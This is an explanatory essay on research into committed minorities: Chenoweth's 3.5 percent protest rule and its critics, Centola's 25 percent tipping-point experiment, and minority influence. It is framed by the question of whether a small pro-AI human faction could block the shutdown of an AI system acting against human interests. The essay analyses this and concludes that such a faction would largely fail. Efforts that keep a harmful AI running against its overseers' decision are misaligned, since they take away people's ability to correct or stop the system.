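# Committed minorities and tipping points: what small factions achieve in politics, and whether a pro-AI faction could block a shutdown

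## What do the 3.5 percent, 25 percent and minority-influence findings each measure?

A committed minority is a group of people who keep to one position whatever others do. Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists have studied how such groups sometimes change what a whole society does, though they are much too small to win a vote. Artificial intelligence raises the same question. If most people opposed an AI system that was acting against human interests, could a few percent who sided with it change the outcome?

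Three findings seem to suggest that a small committed faction could block a shutdown. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) discusses the claim that governments do not survive once 3.5 percent of their population has mobilised against them at a peak event. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that a minority of about a quarter of a group could overturn the group's established convention. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments, begun in the late 1960s, in which small minorities who never wavered shifted some of a majority's judgements. The 3.5 percent figure has become a political slogan. *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* (The Connector, 2026) collects examples of American organisers and broadcasters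 who present it as a guarantee of victory.

The evidence comes from revolutions, an online naming game and a set of coloured slides, so its implications for AI are not obvious. A pro-AI faction consists of people who would act politically to keep AI systems running or unrestricted, for example by voting, giving money, marching, suing or using an office they hold. Someone who only likes an AI product is not a member. Members' motives might be attachment (a person who talks to a chatbot companion every evening and does not want to lose it), conviction (a person who thinks that AI systems have moral claims of their own) or interest (a firm whose business depends on the system).

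A shutdown is a decision by a company, government or court to stop an AI system from running, and the enforcement of that decision. The definition includes enforcement because a faction that loses the argument over the decision might still delay or weaken its enforcement.

### Four ways a small group can matter

A small group can make a country harder to govern by stopping trains with strikes, filling squares with crowds, and leading officials and soldiers to doubt that the rulers will last. According to a summary by the Commons Library, an online library for campaigners, Chenoweth explains that size helps because a very large event harms elites economically and politically, displays public sympathy and builds more of it, and prompts people close to power to defect. Rulers may give way under this pressure without agreeing with the protesters.

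A convention tips because people want to match one another. Once enough people have switched to a new way of doing something, the old way stops working well and most of the others follow. Here too, nobody has to believe the new way is better.

Conversion depends on changing minds. The minority keeps stating its view and refuses to compromise, and some members of the majority start to wonder whether it may be right. Butera and colleagues describe the psychologist Serge Moscovici's distinction between compliance, in which a person goes along in public without believing, and conversion, in which a person's private judgement changes, often with little or no public sign.

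A group can also use its position in an institution to decide a question or block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a substantive resolution, even if the other fourteen members support it. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A small party without a formal veto can have similar leverage as a pivotal group if two larger blocs are evenly balanced and its votes decide the outcome. A small group can also give an official political cover, which is visible support or a respectable reason that makes it less politically risky to take or refuse a step.

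Centola and colleagues describe critical mass theory, in its simplest form, as a theory about ordinary people who have the same social power and resources as everyone else and whose strength is their commitment. The institutional route is different because a veto player's power comes from the rules, so a lukewarm veto player can block a measure as well as a fervent one. This difference is important for a faction that wants to stop a shutdown, because the faction would mostly need to prevent a change, while the other findings concern minorities that set out to cause one.

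In practice the routes overlap. Chenoweth argues that mass protest succeeds partly because insiders defect, meaning that people in institutional positions stop using those positions to support the government. But the evidence for each route is separate, and researchers counted different things.

| Route | Who the minority is | What it is a percentage of | What it does | What counts as success | Kind of evidence |
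|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass action (3.5 percent) | People present at a campaign's largest single event | The country's population | Disrupts the economy and government; encourages defections | Within a year of the peak, the government falls, the occupier leaves or the territory secedes, and the campaign had a discernible effect | Historical record: a dataset that began with 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns, 1900–2006 |
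| Tipping a convention (about 25 percent) | Confederates of the experimenters | Everyone in a group of 20 to 30, confederates included | Keeps using a new name for a pictured face | More than half of the other players adopt the new name | Laboratory: an online experiment with 10 groups, alongside a mathematical model |
| Converting individuals (no threshold) | Two confederates who call blue slides green | The six people in the session | Repeats the same wrong answer without wavering | Others answer "green" aloud, or their private boundary between blue and green moves | Laboratory |
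| Using an institutional position (no fixed percentage) | People who hold votes, offices or a right to refuse | The members of the body that decides | Withholds consent, bargains, delays | The decision goes the group's way, or nobody takes one | Historical record of particular decisions; models of voting rules |

### Conventions, coordination and critical mass

A convention is a shared way of acting that each person follows because the others do. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of a crowded pavement, where it matters little whether people keep left or right as long as they all do the same. A coordination game is an abstract model of such situations, in which people gain by making the same choice as their partners, whichever choice that is. For example, two people play a coordination game when they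 meet and each chooses whether to bow or hold out a hand.

Ye and Zino write the game down with simple payoffs. A player earns 1 for matching a partner on the established choice, 1 + α for matching on the new one, and nothing for a mismatch. The number α measures how much better the new choice is once people have agreed on it. If a share x of a player's contacts has already switched, the new choice earns (1 + α)x on average and the old one earns 1 − x, so the player does better by switching when

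x > 1 / (2 + α).

The threshold is one half when the two choices are equally good (α = 0) and falls to a third when the new one is twice as good (α = 1).

If the choices were equally good, a player who knew exactly what everyone was doing would not switch when only a quarter of the group was committed to the new choice. A quarter can be enough in the model that Centola and colleagues use because players go by their memory of recent partners. A player who happens to meet several committed people in a short stretch switches, which makes everyone else slightly more likely to meet the new choice too.

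Suppose everybody in an office uses one chat app, and a few colleagues move to another, post everything there and never again reply in the old one. Those few are the committed minority. If there are too few of them, colleagues who try the new app find it nearly empty and drift back. With somewhat more, there is usually someone to talk to, and the rest of the office moves over. The critical mass, or tipping point, is the share of the group that the committed minority must exceed for its position to spread to most of the others. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a modelling paper, describes such a threshold in earlier mathematical work, below which the old convention persists and above which the whole population ends up agreeing with the minority.

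A dispute over shutting down an AI system is not a coordination game of this kind, because people who think the system is harming them care which way the decision goes and gain nothing by going along with its defenders. Conventions could play a minor part, for instance in whether people in an office consider it normal to let the system make decisions for them.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

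The 3.5 percent figure measures turnout, not the point at which a convention gives way, so comparing it with the other figures doesn't show that a revolution is easier than a change of vocabulary. Even specialists sometimes put these figures on one scale. Ye and Zino write that studies of the critical mass have produced results from 3.5 to 40 percent, citing Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book on civil resistance and a study of gender in politics.

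In a country of 24 million people, 3.5 percent is 840,000 people in the streets at one event. In a game with 24 players, 3.5 percent is less than one player, and 25 percent is six confederates. A quarter of the country would be six million people, who would all have to keep to the same behaviour in every encounter for as long as it took. Protesting is less demanding, because people may turn out only once.

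The percentages also have different bases. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, define the minority's size as the number of confederates divided by everyone in the group. Six confederates in a group of 24 face 18 other players, three for each confederate, and succeed if at least ten of the 18 come over. In Moscovici's experiment, two confederates faced four participants, so the minority was a third of the group. That is larger than the supposed tipping point, yet the minority came nowhere near taking over. The study's best-known number, 8.42 percent, is the share of participants' answers that called a blue slide green, not the share of people converted, so it doesn't belong in a list of thresholds.

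The kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. Centola and colleagues set the size of each minority themselves, so they can say with some confidence that size made the difference, but only in a game that paid people to match each other. Chenoweth studied past campaigns and could not control their size. A campaign may draw large crowds because the government is already weak or widely hated, and those conditions would then explain part of its victory. Chenoweth therefore calls the 3.5 percent figure a descriptive statistic about past movements and warns against treating it as a recipe.

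### Participants, supporters and sympathisers

The 3.5 percent figure measures participation, and the most common mistake is to read it as a level of support. A participant takes part in an action, where an observer could count them. A supporter tells a pollster that they approve. Sympathisers are a looser and usually larger group who lean towards the cause. They may never march or answer a survey, but they might shelter a protester or decline to help the police. None of these people need be committed in the sense used in the convention experiments, where the confederates held their position by design.

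The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump show that far more people can approve of a protest than take part in it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *The No Kings protests keep growing. Are they having an impact?*, an estimated 5 million people marched in June 2025, and 3.5 percent of the United States would be roughly 12 million. Turnout was therefore about 1.5 percent of the population. Two days after the marches, 49 percent of the 3,341 adults surveyed in YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the “No Kings” protests* (2025) said they approved.

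Other survey questions give numbers in between. After the October 2025 round, which drew an estimated 7 million people, or about 2 percent of the population, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported a poll in which 24 percent of adults knew a participant and a further 9 percent chose an answer that included themselves. In YouGov's *Protests* (2026), 10 percent of adult citizens said they had attended a protest within the past year. That figure is self-reported and covers every cause over a whole year, so it cannot substitute for a head count on one day. These numbers could be used to argue either that the movement had passed 3.5 percent or that it had not.

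Chenoweth's rule uses only the number of people taking part in a single event, not a running total. That number matters partly because it indicates wider support. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, Chenoweth calls large-scale participation "the tip of the iceberg" because public support is usually much broader. Harvard Kennedy School similarly reports that if that many people are active in a movement, a high proportion of the population probably sympathises with it. Chenoweth adds that reaching the threshold without building a broader constituency does not guarantee success.

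The faction in the opening question, by contrast, has the support of only a few percent of the public, and most of the rest oppose it. About one in thirty of those who approved of the June 2025 marches took part. At that rate, a faction supported by 3.5 percent of Americans would bring out roughly 0.1 percent of the population, or some 400,000 people. This is only a rough guide, because a small, fervent group probably turns out at a higher rate than the half of a country that tells a pollster it approves. But even if every supporter marched and the head count reached 3.5 percent, there would be no larger group of sympathizers behind them.

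## Do campaigns that mobilise 3.5 percent of a population succeed?

Campaigns that mobilise 3.5 percent of a population have nearly always succeeded, but very few have reached that level, and at least one that did, in Bahrain, failed. The data come from attempts to overthrow governments, end occupations or secede, so they are a poor guide to disputes over a single policy.

### Where the number came from

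The political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed a similar figure long before 3.5 percent became a slogan. In a three-page note called *The 5% Rule* and a book, both published in 1995, he conjectured that 5 percent of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition movement would ever grow larger than that. He attributed this limit to the free-rider problem. Someone who joins a banned march risks a beating or prison but hardly changes the chance that the government falls, and if it does fall, people who stayed at home enjoy the same freedoms. Most people therefore stay at home, however much they dislike their rulers.

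Chenoweth later checked this conjecture against data collected to test whether unarmed movements do better than armed ones. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) addressed that question in the article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded into a book of the same title. Their dataset, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), lists 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all are maximalist, meaning they sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede, rather than win a reform. Chenoweth and Stephan reported that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. Since 106 of the campaigns were mainly nonviolent, each group had roughly 56 successes.

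They count a campaign as a success only if it achieves its full goal within a year of its peak. This strict standard excludes a movement that brings down a dictator three years after its biggest march, as well as one that wins large concessions but leaves the dictator in office.

Chenoweth and Stephan measured a nonviolent campaign's size by attendance at its peak event, usually a demonstration, and an armed campaign's size by its largest total number of fighters. Counting attendance misses people who strike by staying at home or join a boycott, so it can understate the size of campaigns that rely on those methods.

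In a 2013 TEDxBoulder talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed after mobilising more than 3.5 percent of the population, and that every campaign of that size had been nonviolent. Commons Library's *The success of nonviolent civil resistance* introduces the talk with the stronger claim that a government facing a movement that large must either accommodate it or disintegrate.

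Most successful nonviolent mass movements never mobilised 3.5 percent of a population, as Chenoweth explains in the cautionary paper on the rule, which first appeared in 2020. Yet people also reverse the rule, taking it to mean that most successful movements reached that share. The website of Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, describes it this way.

### How a large crowd puts pressure on a government

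Chenoweth and Stephan share with Gene Sharp, an influential theorist of nonviolent action, the starting idea that even a dictator depends on other people's work. Someone has to collect the taxes, run the trains and guard the palace. Strikes and boycotts withdraw some of that work and cost business owners money until some would prefer a settlement. Large protests also show people who privately disliked the government how many others feel the same, which makes them less afraid of the next march.

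Soldiers and police are especially important because they could disperse the protesters. *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, an online digest of Chenoweth's findings, lists signs of defection short of mutiny: former supporters stop defending the ruler, officials delay routine duties, and security forces do not carry out orders to put down a protest. Large unarmed crowds make defection more likely because, as Commons Library explains, they may include relatives and neighbours of the security forces.

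Nonviolent campaigns take time and organisation. According to the same digest, they last about three years on average. On PolicyCast, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, Chenoweth said that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own, and that the research covers other forms of resistance too. A march is a much weaker threat if everyone returns to work afterwards than a strike by the same number of people.

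If this explanation is right, each kind of pressure should increase with the size of the crowd and depend on who is in it. Larger campaigns should therefore succeed more often, but the explanation gives no reason for victory to become certain at 3.5 percent or any other share.

### How much can so few campaigns show?

At most ten campaigns in the dataset can have reached 3.5 percent, judging by a ranking in Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, an essay by a researcher who has worked with the data. The essay reports that the eleventh-largest campaign was the First Intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation, which mobilised 3.45 percent of the population in 1990. The ranking must be by share of the population, because that was about 150,000 people, far too few for eleventh place by absolute numbers.

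Ten victories and no defeats sounds impressive, but a short run of successes is compatible with a substantial risk of failure. Suppose that campaigns of this size fail with probability p, and that their outcomes are independent of one another. The chance that n of them all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce an unbroken run one time in twenty, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

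p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Campaigns, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |

So even if twenty campaigns had mobilised 3.5 percent of the population and all had won, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent. If there had been only ten, it could be as high as about 25 percent.

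The campaigns were not independent either. Chenoweth's examples of the rule include the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states and the fall of communism in Albania. All three happened while Soviet power in Eastern Europe was collapsing, and a government that might have survived mass protests in 1975 was in a much weaker position by 1990. If the ten campaigns provide only as much information as five independent ones, the bound rises to 45 percent.

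Another problem is that the 3.5 percent threshold lies just above the largest failed campaign. The First Intifada failed by the dataset's standard at 3.45 percent, and every campaign above 3.5 percent succeeded. Anyone can find a threshold with no failures above it in a list of campaigns where the largest one succeeded. The formula assumes that somebody chose the threshold before looking at the outcomes. If they fitted it to the data instead, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

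The record still supports the weaker claim that large campaigns do better than small ones. If each of the ten had had only the average nonviolent campaign's 53 percent chance of success, the probability of all ten succeeding would have been about 1 in 570. Statistical models of the whole dataset also support this claim. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book, and the number of participants strongly predicted success in the two with the most controls. The estimates imply that a campaign with twice as many participants as another, in a country of the same size, has roughly 30 to 40 percent higher odds of success. These models assume that the odds change smoothly with the number of participants, so they cannot show whether there is also a jump at 3.5 percent.

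### Why Bahrain's security forces held

Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 drew more than 6 percent of the population at its peak, and Chenoweth describes it as a decisive failure. In February 2011, protesters, mostly from the country's Shia majority, occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital and called for the Sunni monarchy to give up power. A month later, about a thousand Saudi troops entered Bahrain, along with police from the United Arab Emirates. The king declared a state of emergency, and his forces cleared the roundabout.

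The soldiers and police stayed loyal because they lacked the ties to protesters that usually lead to defections. The monarchy had largely kept Shia citizens out of the army and police and recruited many Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. A riot policeman from Pakistan was unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, and he owed his job and perhaps his citizenship to the king. The Saudi troops also removed the fear of ending up on the losing side, another common reason to defect.

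Who takes part seems to matter in other countries too. *Resistance is not futile* (2026), a comparison of nonviolent campaigns by ethnic groups, reports that campaigns made up only of politically excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged groups. Excluded minorities have still done better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones.

Critics of the rule also cite Brunei, where British troops helped the sultan defeat a revolt in 1962. Many of the rebels were armed, but Chenoweth's wording of the rule covers battles as well as demonstrations, so the case counts. Chenoweth responds that Brunei and Bahrain were both small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors. This is plausible, but it makes the rule less useful, because many other governments have a foreign ally or an army with few ties to the protesters.

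The First Intifada also fits this explanation. The soldiers facing the crowds were Israelis with no relatives among the Palestinians, and they would not have to live under whatever government replaced the occupation. The uprising led to negotiations and the Oslo Accords of 1993, but the occupation continued, so Chenoweth and Stephan coded it as a failure. The Convergence essay points out that the rule, taken literally, implies that 152,000 protesters would have ended the occupation when 150,000 could not.

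### Disputes over the data

Most of these crowds were never carefully counted. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) objects that the dataset depends on accounts of very different movements, written at different times and in different languages. The Convergence essay calls many of the participation figures guesswork, especially for earlier decades. Dworschak could run the fullest models on only 134 of the 323 campaigns because the rest lacked data for at least one of the variables, which include the number of participants.

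Random errors in the counts would tend to blur the link between size and success, so they cannot explain why the link appears. Biased errors could, because if chroniclers exaggerate the crowds of a victorious revolution, winners will look larger than they were. Random errors are still enough to undermine the exact threshold. If the estimate for the First Intifada had been 2 percent higher, a failed campaign would have been above the line from the start. Chenoweth reasonably responds by calling the figure a rule of thumb, but a rule of thumb does not justify treating 3.4 percent and 3.6 percent as different.

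Other critics argue that the dataset leaves out too many failures. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in it. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In a 2016 reply, Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing, but noted that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for including campaigns.

Dworschak argues that failed nonviolent campaigns are the most likely to be missing from the data, because an armed rebellion makes the news even if it loses, while a peaceful movement that dies out may leave little trace. Dworschak took 28 nonviolent failures that the fullest models had left out because of missing information, estimated the missing values, and added some of the campaigns back at random, repeating the exercise 10,000 times. Adding one failed campaign was usually enough to make the advantage of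 nonviolence statistically insignificant. Even without any additions, it was insignificant in three of the book's eight main models. A footnote in the book explains that Chenoweth and Stephan reported those three results as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that others do not hold up under modest changes to the models. In their view, the data do not clearly show that unarmed movements do much better than armed ones, but they added that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables on the book's web page in April 2026. In August they issued a working paper, listed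 on the *Data Projects* page of Erica Chenoweth's website as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

This dispute is mainly about whether unarmed campaigns do better than armed ones, and it weakens the 3.5 percent figure less. Historians are much less likely to overlook a crowd of one in thirty of a country's inhabitants than a few hundred protesters whom the police dispersed in an afternoon. A more serious doubt about the figure is whether the crowds brought the governments down.

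### Did the crowds cause the victories?

One alternative explanation is that violence contributed to these campaigns' success. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, point out that the dataset classes a campaign as violent only if it was an armed conflict with at least a thousand battle deaths. Its nonviolent list therefore includes many campaigns that involved riots, arson and fights with the police. During Serbia's uprising of 2000, which Chenoweth has offered as a key example of nonviolent success, protesters broke through police lines with a bulldozer and set fire to the parliament building.

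Kadivar and Ketchley studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots tended to precede an expansion of political rights, but had no significant link to a loss of rights. They argue that attacks on police stations in Egypt in 2011 helped peaceful protesters by drawing officers away from the demonstrations. Alexei Anisin reclassified the campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data, separating strictly nonviolent campaigns from those with unarmed violence, such as throwing stones, or violence in response to repression. He found that the strictly nonviolent campaigns did worse than the original study had suggested, and that those with some unarmed violence did better.

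Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that Anisin's categories are as debatable as the ones he replaced. He classed Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993 as unarmed violence, although only 2 percent of its 147 recorded events included rock-throwing. They also suggest that size could explain his result, because a very large movement is more likely to win, to include some people who throw stones, and to have reporters present when they do. In *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), Anisin responds by defending unarmed violence as a separate category and describing ways it could help a campaign succeed.

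In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock examined 106 nonviolent campaigns and found that a simultaneous armed struggle did not improve their chances of success. Chenoweth's later work suggests that organised armed violence makes success less likely and that the effect of unarmed violence is ambiguous. The crowds that exceeded 3.5 percent were mostly unarmed, but not all of them were peaceful.

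A large turnout could also result from a movement's strength, and a movement whose opponent was already close to collapse might have won with half the crowd. The timing can mislead too. Suppose a general announces on Tuesday that his men will not shoot, and the campaign's biggest march takes place on Wednesday because people now feel safe. The dataset would record a huge crowd followed by the fall of the government, although the decisive event, the general's announcement, came before the march.

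The choice of tactics may depend on expected support in the same way. Onken and colleagues cite research suggesting that movements with wide potential support choose nonviolence because they can turn out large crowds, while movements without it are more likely to take up arms. Part of the success of nonviolent campaigns would then come from the popularity that led them to choose nonviolence.

Chenoweth concedes much of this. In the 2020 paper, Chenoweth describes momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and staying power as probably no less important than numbers, and often needed before a movement can reach 3.5 percent. Chenoweth has also warned that the movements in the data were not trying to reach a threshold, since nobody had proposed one, and that most of them organised without digital tools. Reaching that size took years of recruiting, training and planning. If organisers can now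 use social media to turn out as many people without that work, the same headcount may indicate much less strength.

### Why campaigns have failed more often since 2010

The original data end in 2006. Chenoweth reports that success rates have fallen in recent years for both nonviolent and violent campaigns. Chenoweth warns on the website of the Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group, that authoritarianism is winning, "particularly against pro-democracy movements".

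Chenoweth attributes the decline largely to governments adapting. Authoritarian rulers have studied earlier revolutions, shared methods and trained their armies and police in ways that discourage defection. If soldiers are now less likely to change sides, a crowd of a given size should achieve less than it did in 1989. In the newer data, recent campaigns also bring out fewer people and gain less leverage over their opponents.

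Few recent movements have come near 3.5 percent participation, so it is hard to say whether the rule itself still holds. Chenoweth's list of campaigns that fit the rule includes two from after 2010, the Egyptian protests of 2012 to 2013 and the Sudanese uprising that began in 2019. Both illustrate Chenoweth's caution that a victory may not last. The Egyptian army took power in 2013, and Sudan's generals seized control again in 2021.

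### Does the figure apply to democracies?

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018, aimed to mobilise 3.5 percent of the population to change government policy. Matthews (2020), a researcher and member of the movement, argues that this misused the evidence. The campaigns in the data mostly aimed to overthrow autocratic governments, whereas Extinction Rebellion wanted elected governments to cut emissions faster. Matthews thinks the mistake led the movement to pursue mass disruption instead of strategies that might have suited it better. Chenoweth has also said that the finding may not extend to movements with other kinds of goals.

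Mass protest probably works differently against an elected government than against a dictator. A dictator may stay in power only as long as soldiers are willing to use force against the public, so a large crowd that wins over the soldiers can end his rule. An elected government has a mandate from voters and rarely needs the army to stay in office. Its opponents can remove it at the next election if they have the votes, and if they don't, ministers can point out that most of the country disagrees with the protesters. Protests in a democracy therefore work mainly by changing what voters think, what they care about and whether they vote.

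Researchers have found political effects from protests involving far less than 3.5 percent of a population. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was dry, more people attended, and Republican candidates won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. This is better evidence that turnout matters than anything in the historical data on revolutions, because the weather did not depend on how strong the movement already was locally. The rallies involved well under 1 percent of Americans, and their effect was to shift some votes.

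Protests can also lead people who dislike them to vote against the protesters' cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined protests by Black Americans in the 1960s. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, but violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

The "No Kings" demonstrations are the best-known attempt to apply the 3.5 percent figure to an elected government. Organisers counted about 5 million people in June 2025, 7 million in October and 8 million in the third round. That last count is about 2.3 percent of the US population, some 4 million people short of 3.5 percent. Data journalists independently estimated that 4 to 6 million people joined the June protests, a range as wide as the growth between the first two rounds.

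Reaching 12 million protesters would not by itself show that the protests will succeed. The demonstrators object to how President Trump uses his office, but few are trying to overthrow the government, so the protests would not qualify for the dataset. One could argue that the United States is no longer a clear-cut democracy, which would make evidence from autocracies relevant. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which governments rolled back democratic freedoms. Nearly 70 percent of the countries ended up under authoritarian rule, although most of those that did so in the past 30 years later reversed course. These figures are a reason to take democratic decline seriously, but they do not show what a crowd of 12 million would achieve while elections and courts still function.

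### What the figure implies for an unpopular cause

A faction that defends something most people oppose would struggle to use any of the methods that worked for these movements. Crowds won over soldiers and officials partly because the protesters were their relatives and neighbours, but when a faction is unpopular, an official's relatives probably oppose it. A strike by a few percent of workers is much easier to withstand when the rest of the workforce is glad to fill in. The majority can also march, and it has more people to draw on.

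The many campaigns that succeeded with less than 3.5 percent of the population also give a pro-AI faction little reason to expect success, because they usually had the support of a much larger public. If most people support the government's decision to shut down the AI, a turnout of 1 or 2 percent mostly shows how few people object.

Bahrain may be the most instructive case for a small faction, because the smaller side won. The monarchy belonged to a Sunni minority and faced a protest movement with broad support among the Shia majority. It survived because it controlled the army, the police and the state payroll, and because a powerful neighbour was willing to send troops. A pro-AI faction of a few percent could not expect to win through mass protest, so it would similarly have to rely on its allies and the positions its members held.

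## What did the experiment behind the 25 percent figure show?

A faction too small for mass protest might still change how the people around it behave. The best experimental evidence for this comes from Centola and colleagues, who found that about a quarter of the players in an online game could get the rest to abandon a name they had all been using. Minorities of 21 percent or less had almost no success. The experiment covered only ten groups, however, and the players had no reason to care which name they used.

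### How the game worked

Damon Centola's team used a naming game. Pairs drawn from a group try to use the same name for an object, and a convention forms. The researchers recruited 194 people through the web in 2015 and randomly assigned them to ten groups. Each group had 20 to 30 members, including confederates who followed the researchers' instructions.

Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a man or a woman for the whole session. In each round the software paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Each player then saw what the partner had typed and moved on to a new partner.

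Players could not see what the whole group was doing. They did not know who their current partner was, whether they had met before, or how many people were playing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Yet every group soon settled on one name, because a player whose last three partners typed "Anna" will probably do best by typing "Anna" next time. Centola and Baronchelli had already run this kind of game with groups of up to 96 people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015).

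During this first phase, most of the confederates typed nothing. Once all but at most two of the ordinary players were using the same name, the confederates all began typing the same new name and kept to it until the session ended. The researchers chose it from names that had often caught on in earlier games, so that it would be as natural a choice as the old one.

### The jump between 21 and 25 percent

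The ten groups formed five pairs, matched by size. In each pair, one group had a minority below 25 percent and the other had one of at least 25 percent. The smaller minorities all failed. By the final round, an average of 6 percent of the ordinary players in their groups were using the new name, and players who tried it tended to go back to the old one. All the larger minorities succeeded: those of 25 to 27 percent converted 72 to 100 percent of the other players, and one of 31 percent converted everyone.

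In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola describes one pair of groups with 20 members each. Four confederates had no effect on one group, while five converted all 15 ordinary players in the other.

Centola and colleagues report P = 0.01 for the difference between the larger and smaller minorities. Their test ranks the ten groups by how many players adopted the new name. If the minority's size made no difference, the five groups with larger minorities would be equally likely to land in any five of the ten places. Only two of the 252 possible arrangements put those groups all at the top or all at the bottom, so the chance of a split this complete is 2/252, or about 0.008, which is the lowest value this test can give with five groups of each kind.

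However, the test would have given the same result if adoption had risen smoothly with the size of the minority. The evidence for a tipping point is how steeply adoption rose, from an average of 6 percent to at least 72 percent.

The researchers did not test any minority between 21 and 25 percent. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a summary written from the researchers' point of view, lists failed minorities of 17, 19 and 21 percent. Centola told Scientific American that a 24 percent minority has little effect, although no group had a minority of that size. The results alone put the threshold for this game between 21 and 25 percent, and the more exact figure comes from a mathematical model.

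### Why a quarter can be enough

In the model, each simulated player remembers the names its last M partners used and picks the most common one. If both names pay the same, that name also has the highest expected payoff. The confederates ignore this rule and always use the new name. With M set to about 12, the rule correctly predicts 80 percent of real players' choices. In earlier models, players pick a remembered name at random, and a committed minority of about 10 percent is enough to tip the group, which does not fit the experiment.

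Luck matters because 12 meetings are a small sample. Suppose 30 percent of a group uses the new name. About 4 percent of the ordinary players will happen to have encountered it in most of their last 12 meetings, and they switch. Another 8 percent will have encountered the two names equally often, and about half of them switch if they choose at random. Each switch makes further switches more likely.

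A simplified calculation, which does not appear in the paper, shows how this leads to a threshold. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the share of the whole group using the new name, confederates included. Let f(x) be the chance that an ordinary player picks the new name. If K is the number of the 12 remembered partners who used it, and players choose at random when there is a tie, then

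f(x) = P(K > 6) + ½ P(K = 6),

where K follows a binomial distribution with 12 draws and probability x. The committed players always use the new name, and a fraction f(x) of the others do, so use of the new name stays steady when

x = C + (1 − C) f(x).

Solving for C gives the size of minority that would hold use of the name at any given level:

C = (x − f(x)) / (1 − f(x)).

| Share of the group using the new name (x) | Chance that an ordinary player picks it (f) | Committed share that holds use at this level (C) |
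|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.2 percent | 19.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 3.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.8 percent | 24.1 percent |
| 32 percent | 10.3 percent | 24.2 percent |
| 35 percent | 14.9 percent | 23.6 percent |
| 40 percent | 24.7 percent | 20.4 percent |

A committed minority of 22.3 percent gets stuck when 25 percent of the group is using its name, having converted only about one in thirty of the other players. The largest minority that can get stuck is 24.2 percent, and it does so when about 32 percent of the group is using its name. With a larger minority, use of the name keeps rising until nearly everyone has switched. This agrees with the simulations by Centola and colleagues, who found that the threshold approaches 24.3 percent in large groups.

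A minority only just above the threshold gains ground slowly at first. If 25 percent of players are committed, the calculated share using their name rises from 25 percent to 27.6, then 29.0, then 30.1 percent, with each step long enough for players to replace their old memories. Growth is slowest near 32 percent and speeds up afterwards. In the simulations in Centola and colleagues' supplement, minorities of 25 to 30 percent did not reliably win over the whole group within 45 rounds, the average length of a real session.

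### How memory and preferences move the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how many past encounters people remember. If they remember four (M = 4), the simplified calculation gives a threshold of exactly one ninth. People with longer memories are less likely to be misled by a chance run of encounters with the minority, so the minority has to be larger.

| Partners remembered (M) | Threshold in the simplified calculation | Threshold in the published simulations |
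|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 percent | Just over 10 percent |
| 12 | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 100 | 39 percent | 40 percent |

As memory becomes very long, the threshold approaches one half, as it would for players who knew exactly how common each name was.

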